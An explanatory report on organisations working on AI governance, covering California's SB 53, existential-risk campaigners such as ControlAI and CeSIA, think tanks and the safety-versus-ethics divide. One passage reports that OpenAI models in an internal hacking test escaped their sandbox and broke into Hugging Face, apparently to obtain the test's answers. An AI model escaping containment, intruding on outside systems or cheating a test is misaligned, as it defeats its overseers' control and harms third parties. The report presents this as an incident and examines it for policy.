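# Organisations working on AI governance: who engages governments, companies and the public

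## What AI governance organisations do and how they are sorted

AI governance means the laws, company rules, standards and public pressure that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies make the binding decisions, and several hundred outside organisations try to influence them. These organisations fall roughly into three types. Existential-risk groups say their main purpose is to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Think tanks, either independent or inside universities, work mainly through research and briefings. Rights groups worked on digital rights, civil rights, consumer protection or labour before they took up AI.

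Definitions of AI governance vary in breadth. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022), an overview of work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term effects, uses a definition from the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that covers norms, politics and institutions as well as laws. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen and colleagues (2024) argue that governance should include public investment and the health of democracy as well as risk management. Their definition includes a group that campaigns for publicly owned computing power, which would barely count under a definition limited to managing risk.

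AI governance organisations target governments, companies and the public. Governments pass laws, sign treaties and run regulators. At companies, boards oversee executives, and teams decide which products to release. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Members of the public matter as voters, customers and employees. These targets overlap in practice. At the end of September 2026, for example, leaders of the largest US AI companies met President Trump and signed voluntary safety standards with him, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

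### One law from research to enforcement

A rule usually passes through five stages: research, drafting, advocacy, adoption and enforcement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been through all five.

The research followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a policy framework, and they reported in June 2025. Their approach, "trust but verify", let companies design their own risk management but required them to disclose it and gave public bodies a way to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains this approach as a response to poor evidence, since rules written too early may entrench bad policy, rules written too late may leave people exposed,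 and disclosure at least produces information for later rules.

On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments that wrote the experts' recommendations into SB 53, according to Encode AI (2025), which co-sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and often helps to write it. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the full duties fall on a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million the year before. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

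Organisations campaigned both for and against SB 53. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes a multi-year campaign for the bill, and the committee's list of supporters includes the Existential Risk Observatory, Oakland Privacy, the state federation of labor unions and Anthropic. Trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Writing jointly with another association, TechNet and the California Chamber cited the experts' report against the draft, because it had warned that thresholds based on company size would miss small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. The associations also asked for 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty.

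They did not get the 60 days, but the bill was weakened to address opposition concerns. By September it no longer required independent audits from 2030, the top penalty had dropped from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. Some categories of reportable incident now covered only events that caused actual harm.

Newsom signed the bill soon after, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since produced similar frameworks. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the threat to state rules from a December 2025 presidential order that seeks a uniform national policy. When a federal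 law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, lawyers call it preemption.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The audit requirement had been removed from the bill, so in this case an outside group checked compliance by reading published documents.

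A harder case came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report this because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state took the same view of the threshold. The late amendment on actual harm probably opened this gap, or at least widened it. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September over the hack and other incidents, but the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena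 on OpenAI* (2026) does not name SB 53 as the legal basis.

The last stage then influenced the drafting. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI, which had opposed California's 2024 bill, asked the state to extend its AI safety law to models still in training or evaluation.

### Three families, and industry

Existential-risk groups grew out of a small research community of the 2000s and 2010s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the US-based Future of Life Institute followed in the next decade. Many of their people came from effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good with the resources one has, and held some form of longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today.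 Their central technical worry was that nobody knew how to make a very capable system reliably do what its makers intend. The field was still small in early 2022, when *The longtermist AI governance landscape* guessed that around 60 people were working on AI governance for longtermist reasons. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models drew over 30,000 signatures.

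Most of the famous think tanks long predate AI governance. The Carnegie Endowment dates from 1910 and Brookings from 1916, and both added AI to existing work on security, economics and technology. Newer institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, were set up to focus on data or emerging technology. People move freely between all these institutions and the organisations they study. Of those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one now works at the California office that receives incident reports under that law, two at Coefficient Giving, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

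Rights groups worked on surveillance, policing, credit and consumer fraud for decades before these became questions about AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, was founded in 1990. These groups turned to algorithms in the 2010s, as courts, employers and lenders began using software to score people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Academic research on such bias soon had its own conferences. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says this field is distinguished by its attention to the communities that AI affects.

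The three families encounter industry groups everywhere they work. These include both trade associations, such as TechNet, and super PACs, which are US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Companies do not always take the same position as the associations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI transparency bill, while the associations opposed it, and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

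### "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

Organisations in any of these families may also be labelled "AI safety" or "AI ethics". "AI safety" usually refers to work on preventing catastrophe and loss of control as systems grow more capable, and "AI ethics" to work on fairness, accountability, transparency and harms that people already suffer. Existential-risk groups tend to get the safety label and rights groups the ethics label, while think tanks are split between the two.

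The AI ethics and AI safety communities argued publicly over the 2023 pause letter, which critics on the ethics side faulted for focusing on speculative dangers while companies were already doing harm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the opposition is largely a stereotype. They find the labels misleading, since concern for future generations is an ethical position and biased policing is a safety matter for the people it affects. Both communities distrust corporate self-restraint, want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. Many other groups, including security professionals, open-source developers and libertarians, fit neither stereotype, and opinions on open models or on how near human-level AI is do not divide neatly between the two communities.

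Bristow and colleagues accept that the disagreement is real, and think its root is how likely people find it that AI systems will escape human control. Safety researchers expect this eventually if development continues, whereas ethics researchers put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. That was a fair summary in 2024. The Hugging Face break-in makes the ethics researchers' position harder to hold in its simplest form, though a contained hack is far from extinction. Values differ too, with one side weighing total welfare, including that of future people, and the other giving priority to those who are worst off now. Ethics researchers also complain that talk of extinction flatters AI companies and draws money and attention away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references because the topic is sensitive, so readers cannot check every charge they report.

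*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides firmer evidence from 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model scored each paper's full text on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 tried to bridge the fields critically, and 32 attacked the other side outright. Papers in both fields still raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Network studies such as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also find a structural divide.

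So the binary describes fairly accurately whom the two fields write for, but not what they care about. The 95.4% needs some care because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, as an ordinary technical paper on biased lending would not. Papers also don't show who lobbies with whom, and organisations that seldom cite each other can still support the same bill. A California State Senate press release names the sponsors of the vetoed SB 1047 as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (an extinction-focused group), Economic Security California Action (an economic-justice group) and Encode Justice (a youth group).

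### The grid and the evidence for it

Setting the families against the targets gives nine cells.

| | Governments | AI companies | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk groups | | | |
| Think tanks | | | |
| Rights groups | | | |

Some organisations fit two rows because existential-risk groups are defined by their purpose, think tanks by their method and rights groups by their history. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside the Future of Humanity Institute and works as a think tank. Encode began in 2020 as a youth campaign against algorithmic risk scores in California's bail system and has since co-sponsored two bills on catastrophic risk. People within the same organisation can also have different motives. A commenter on the 2022 overview pointed out that very few people at CSET, which the overview listed among the places doing such work, were there for longtermist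 reasons.

Seven kinds of evidence can help fill the cells, and each has a blind spot:

- Organisations' own documents describe aims and successes, and seldom mention private meetings or failed efforts.
- Directories and staff counts reflect whom the compiler knows. The 2022 overview comes with an admission that it has surely left out important groups.
- Grant records cover only the funders that publish them.
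- Lobbying registers and meeting logs miss informal advice, which is how much think-tank influence works.
- Consultation responses, the written views that public bodies invite on planned rules, leave out groups without the staff to write them.
- Case studies of laws and elections favour the fights that drew attention, and their records can be stale or untidy. The SB 53 committee warned that some listed positions might predate the latest amendments, and Encode appears among the supporters under three versions of its name.
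- Records of dealings with companies stop at confidentiality. SB 53 itself exempts incident reports and companies' internal risk assessments from California's public records law.

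## Existential-risk groups in their own documents

Existential-risk groups write a lot about themselves in impact reports, on campaign pages and in long posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with their staff and donors. Groups that depend on donations have a reason to overstate their results, so the results they report need to be read with some caution.

Most of these groups now campaign about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task. The eight groups in the table differ mainly in whom they try to persuade.

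| Group | Founded | Country | Main target | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | US | Policymakers and the public | An international halt to work on superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | US | The public and legislators | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Encode | 2020 | US | State and federal legislators | Transparency and child-safety laws |
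| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and its Action Fund | 2022 | US | Researchers and politicians | Recognition of extinction risk, and binding safety rules |
| ControlAI | 2023 | UK | Legislators | A ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Netherlands | The public | A pause in training the most powerful models |
| CeSIA | 2024 | France | Ministries and international bodies | International red lines and enforcement of the EU's AI Act |
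| AI Futures Project | 2024 | US | Policymakers and their advisers | A US–China agreement on advanced AI |

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on the theory of controlling advanced AI, and has since turned to communications. Its leaders' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in 2025. CAIS became known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Cheat sheet*, a page of notes for volunteer lobbyists, counts more than 695 scientists and public figures who signed it. CAIS's political arm, the Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, which was vetoed.

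FLI has gathered far more names, with over 136,000 signatures on its Statement on Superintelligence, according to the same volunteer notes. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), the signatories of that October 2025 letter include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. FLI also grades AI companies on their safety practices.

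Encode works through legislation and the courts. When OpenAI tried to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, Encode filed a court brief warning that the change would weaken accountability, according to *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later imposed legal controls on the new structure. Other groups pressed the same officials, and nobody can say how much the brief contributed.

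PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests, the largest of which so far drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes detailed scenarios. *AI 2027* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a way out that depends on a US–China agreement by 2029.

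These organisations are small relative to their goals. ControlAI, one of the most visible, had between 9 and 15 employees during 2025 and early 2026.

### Outsider campaigning: ControlAI

People in the field distinguish insider strategies, which influence policy from within established institutions, from outsider strategies, which try to change the political environment. ControlAI's method counts as outsider campaigning, although its staff spend much of their time in legislators' offices, because each meeting leads to a request for a public commitment.

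ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that he had also co-founded ControlAI. Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI first designs policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then informs every relevant person in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and tries to persuade each to take a position.

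ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament and began by emailing strangers, García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. About 42% of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for the House of Lords, and the rest for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two people from ControlAI usually attended. They explained the risk, answered questions and asked the parliamentarian to support a short statement.

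The statement says that Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but does not ask for a ban.

About half of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That is a high rate, though people who accept a meeting with a group called ControlAI are probably more open to its message than their colleagues. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing the team to other members, and García Martínez says the message then spread faster and faster.

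The signature counts do not show that acceleration. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), by the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, gives more than 110 supporters by January 2026. The total reached 125 on 5 May. It was still "more than 125" at the end of July, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). The campaign may have already won over the people easiest to persuade, or its staff may have moved on to legislation.

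*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest and cheapest, with about three full-time staff working on UK legislators. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose this. They also chose the comparison campaigns.

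ControlAI's lead is smaller than it first appears. Its 125 signatories include 32 from the devolved legislatures, which leaves 93 at Westminster in what the comparison counts as 16 months, or about 70 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 a year. But García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the comparison does, which lowers ControlAI's rate to about 56. Counting only members of the Commons, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, was clearly faster. It gained 87 in about a year, against roughly 46 in 16 months for ControlAI, or about 35 a year. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and a friendly press, while almost no one in Parliament was discussing superintelligence in 2024. ControlAI did well from a hard starting point, but its allies claim more than these figures support.

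Emails from constituents helped less than the meetings. ControlAI's online tool lets the public write to their legislators, and British subscribers have sent over 10,000 messages. lgonza credits the messages with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

ControlAI treats signatures as a step towards legislation, and its clearest success is the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Sobel joined the coalition, and in March 2026 he proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI advised on the text, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Two Lords debates in January touched on superintelligence. In one, a peer urged the government to recognise an extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament,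 2026), which are ControlAI's own demands in almost the same order.

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the bill would create criminal offences, restrict the precursors of superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines the banned systems by their ability to make the authorities ineffective in a way that seriously damages national security. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, but such bills very rarely pass.

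Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a treaty. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

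The letter suggests that many legislators who signed a mild statement on regulation will go further when ControlAI asks. But supporters don't all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which fits poorly with a campaign to hold the technology back. ControlAI would reply that it opposes only superintelligence.

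In Canada, ControlAI started with a bolder request. Its *Campaign Statement* there asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence. Its only employee in the country, Samuel Buteau, a former researcher at the Mila institute in Quebec, briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, according to ControlAI. Two Senate committees and two House committees heard the group's witnesses, and the leaders of MIRI and FLI testified in the same run of hearings.

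According to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, more than 30 MPs and senators supported the campaign at launch. The supporters' page lists only 13 names, but one of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so a single party's decision probably accounts for more than half the total. Persuading a party is worth more than persuading the same number of individuals separately, but it is weaker evidence of how well one-to-one briefing works.

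### Insider work: CeSIA

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, works mostly in private. It briefs ministerial offices in Paris and officials at international bodies, and it is helping the EU AI Office to develop tests for harmful manipulation under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The group's head explained the reasoning for this approach in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026).

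The essay sorts policymakers into four levels. At level 0 they know that serious people see a large problem, at level 1 they believe in the risk themselves, at level 2 they push for safety, and at level 3 they do so even when they have to give something up. In the author's experience, at least a third of the policymakers at international forums have not reached level 0. The job is to move perhaps a thousand ministers, advisers, senior officials and journalists up the scale through repeated conversation, since a single half-hour meeting changes almost nothing. Super PACs spend their money on voters and rarely reach these people.

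Insiders depend on officials' trust, and the essay describes how CeSIA used it. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities. CeSIA took the news to ministers' advisers, who wanted to discuss cybersecurity but went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. CeSIA's head told them that Anthropic was good at marketing but that the underlying trend was real. An outsider campaign would have found it harder to concede the point about marketing. The head also admits that CeSIA was too slow and made mistakes.

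Insider work can lead groups to play down the risks that concern them. In one international consultation, about ten civil-society organisations wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. Most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on things AI must never do. The drafters feared that officials would discard the letter if it mentioned a danger the officials did not believe in. CeSIA argued for two weeks, declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks. CeSIA had also softened its language, removing the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. Its head now calls that an error.

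The essay suggests that an organisation can get round the problem and keep its reputation for moderation by inviting somebody else to be blunt. AI Safety Connect, which runs events beside the international AI summits, has brought policymakers to meet Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who estimates the chance of AI-caused doom at 99.999%. Some of the policymakers left shaken.

These claims are harder to check than ControlAI's list of names. CeSIA's head believes CeSIA was the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions, but the presentations were private and the essay doesn't name the institutions. The estimate of how many policymakers have reached level 0 is one person's impression. The essay argues for more money and people for the kind of work CeSIA does, and its author admits to having an interest in this.

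### Whether to say "extinction"

ControlAI and the head of CeSIA agree that campaigners should name the worst outcome. Others in the movement think this puts people off and want to start with harms people can already see.

ControlAI's evidence is its own experience. When it first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians signed it. García Martínez concludes that a group should not change its core message because of early feedback from a few people. Honesty is also practical, because politicians compare notes and will notice if a group tells each party something different.

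CeSIA's head adds that an official who adopts a rule without understanding the reason for it cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient. Officials also hear about catastrophe only if someone raises it, so silence spreads. Of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, one contains the word "takeover".

The case for talking about nearer harms first rests on studies of the general public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to the field, relies most on a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured how willing each group was to act. On their index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction, which came last, 14. The essay also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people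 in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while campaigners were talking about it more.

The trial is the best evidence on either side because participants were randomly assigned what to read. The index is presumably relative, since its top item scores exactly 100, so extinction's score of 14 means that it moved people much less than pollution did, not that it moved 14% of them. The survey is weaker support, since concern may have fallen because people got used to chatbots, regardless of what campaigners said.

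The essay also compares the 300 people at PauseAI's biggest protest with the 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is weak because signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a protest. FLI's superintelligence statement is a closer match for the petition, with over 136,000 signatures, though they came from around the world and the statement has not stopped anything.

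Much of this disagreement is about audiences. A legislator who gives ControlAI half an hour can ask questions, unlike a voter who glances at a leaflet. The founder accepts this in the essay and praises ControlAI's results with parliamentarians. The two camps disagree about whether politicians will pass and keep strong rules without pressure from voters. The founder thinks they won't, and points to the UK's Online Safety Act. That law grew out of public anger over harm to children, including the death of the teenager Molly Russell, and Parliament has kept extending it despite industry opposition. The Act is a fair precedent for the lasting influence of a popular cause, but a weaker one for moving from visible harms to extinction, because its extensions have mostly stayed with online content and platforms.

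CeSIA's head also takes seriously the possibility that people come to worry about catastrophe only through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health, and suggests that much past advocacy may have been wasted if so. Very little research tests this. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the US and UK found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. This weakens the separate complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, at least for individual readers.

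Readers of the newsletter Transformer, replying to an article that urged the movement to broaden its message, warned that making AI safety part of a general left-wing programme would lose the support of conservatives, which any US campaign needs under the current administration. One reply objected to putting the worst-affected people first, arguing that extinction would affect everyone equally.

### What about 30 insiders said in 2025

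The groups also disagree about which policies to ask for. In mid-2025 BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, tried to map the disagreement by speaking to about 30 people, from policy researchers to grassroots campaigners, mainly in the UK.

Almost every organisation wanted more public-facing work. Most British people express concern about AI and support regulating it, but far fewer call it a priority, which gives politicians little reason to act. Several interviewees also wanted a hopeful message, because they thought politicians could defend "safe AI innovation" more easily than the prevention of human extinction.

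Interviewees said organisations coordinated through group chats, monthly meetings and chance conversations. One organisation might pay for expensive polling while another campaigned on the same subject without knowing the results existed. Groups also made conflicting policy demands. One interviewee said this gave the government the impression that civil society could not agree on what it wanted, which made it easier to do nothing.

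Thirty interviews can show that a problem exists and how it looks from inside. If several people independently describe learning too late about each other's work, coordination is poor for at least those people. The interviews cannot show how common the problem is, because BlueDot does not explain how it chose the 30 people or what it asked them. The claim about the government's impression comes from one campaigner, not an official. Both the interviewees and BlueDot also had an interest in the main finding, since people who work in advocacy tend to believe that it needs more people, and BlueDot trains newcomers to the field. Still, a separate survey of AI safety leaders, cited by 80,000 Hours, also ranked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field for its importance. That group probably includes many researchers, who have less to gain from this conclusion.

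When the interviews took place, the UK government was expected to bring forward a comprehensive AI bill in 2026, and the interviewees disagreed sharply about it. Some thought the bill would use up political capital on weak rules, and that the UK's AI Security Institute might lose its privileged access to companies' models as a result. Others saw a rare opportunity because ministers were worried about catastrophic risk and other countries were watching what Britain did. Most agreed that public support would help, whatever the bill contained. By mid-2026 the bill had stalled, and ControlAI had written its own.

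## Think tanks and university institutes in their own documents

Think tanks describe their influence in more restrained terms than campaign groups do. ControlAI counts signatures, while a think tank's annual report lists briefings, testimony and former fellows who now work in government. Donors read these reports too, so the claims of influence in them need the same caution as those of campaign groups.

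| Kind of institute | Examples | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Founded out of concern for advanced AI | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Simon Institute | Rules for the most capable models, chips, international institutions |
| Security and general policy | CSET, RAND, Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Carnegie Endowment, Brookings | Competition with China, military use, the economy |
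| Public interest | Ada Lovelace Institute | Effects on people and public services |
| Market-oriented or conservative | Foundation for American Innovation, Abundance Institute, Cato Institute | Growth, competition, limits on regulation |

GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025. It ended that year with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, and had spent $11.9 million, almost double the previous year's spending, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Much of its research aims to quantify worries about AI. In one study, Luca Righetti asked what companies' tests of biological capabilities imply about terrorism. He considered a scenario in which AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by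 a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on an assumed death toll that has nothing to do with AI. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the study, and their median estimates were similar, with wide uncertainty.

LawAI has 28 staff, mainly in Washington and Cambridge, England. Its lawyers analyse existing statutes and develop new ideas, such as "law-following AI", a requirement that AI agents refuse to act illegally. IAPS focuses on chips, export controls and national security. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks, and the Simon Institute is active around the UN in Geneva.

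Among the security institutes, Georgetown University's CSET is known for its data research. Its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military to see which companies supply it. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), that work informed congressional oversight of chip exports, and the chairman of the House committee on China spoke at CSET's conference on the work. RAND does much of its research under contract to the US government.

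The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect people and society. The AI Now Institute in New York researches similar subjects, but it also campaigns, which makes it more like the rights groups. The market-oriented institutes generally want fewer new rules, though they have ties to other AI governance organisations. In 2025, for example, the Foundation for American Innovation published a GovAI researcher's proposals for how the US Department of Labor could track AI's effect on jobs, and it has hired at least one former GovAI fellow.

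### From a paper to a decision

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by LawAI, defines its field as "the study and shaping" of the systems that govern AI, so the field includes influencing those systems as well as studying them. The review estimates that it covers at best 70% of the relevant work, partly because much of that work is never published. Institutes' publications are therefore an incomplete guide to how they reach officials.

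Institutes reach governments most directly when a government asks for their help. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on legal aspects of the code's safety chapter, and GovAI's policy director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Both institutes had access to the drafting process, but their reports don't show which passages they changed.

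Some institutes write legal text. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists model legislation among its services to state and federal legislatures, without naming the bills. LawAI also commented on the draft of the expert report that led to SB 53, California's AI transparency law. It recommended changes on definitions, whistleblowers and liability, and was satisfied with the final report. Others commented too, so this doesn't show that LawAI's comments caused the changes.

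In June 2025, while Congress was debating a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws, LawAI published an analysis arguing that the moratorium raised problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of such bills. It briefed congressional staff, and journalists reported on its memos. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Because senators voted it down rather than having it struck under the Byrd Rule, the legal argument may have mattered less than opposition from both Republicans and Democrats.

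Testimony is the easiest route to check because it is public. CSET staff testified to Congress twice in 2025, once on trade secrets in AI and once on Chinese technology transfer. Winter testified to a European Parliament committee that the AI Office needed more capacity and that Europe should require law-following AI. Committees often invite witnesses who support a case their members already want to make, so an invitation is weak evidence that a witness changed anyone's mind.

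Institutes also influence decisions by supplying the people who make them. In 2025 GovAI chose 81 people for three-month fellowships from about 18,000 applications, by one count in its report (the director's introduction gives 74). It also seconded staff to the UK's technology ministry and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its former fellows went to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, and about 60% of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That figure is weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, since people selected from so many applicants would often have found such jobs anyway. IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, and its *Compute Policy* staff page lists former officials of the US Senate, the White House and the British Treasury.

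LawAI has used several of these routes with the European AI Office. Its director advised the office and asked Parliament to strengthen it. Two former LawAI researchers joined the office in 2025, and three more alumni were due to follow in 2026. LawAI presents this as help for an understaffed regulator, which is fair, since the office's annual budget was smaller than the €190 million pay package that Meta reportedly offered one researcher. But the office now depends on a small group of people for advice, staff and political support, and an outsider with a different view of AI would find it hard to join that group.

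Summary figures on influence are less informative than examples like these. The Australian Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* says the institute shaped 80% of the government's AI guides for industry, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* says it issued 97 recommendations. "Shaped" could mean anything from commenting on a guide to writing its first draft, and the number of recommendations doesn't show whether anyone followed them.

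### One recommendation: checking where AI chips are

The United States bars exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the ban. Typically a shell company imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China this way in three months of 2025. Officials had no reliable way to locate a chip after its sale.

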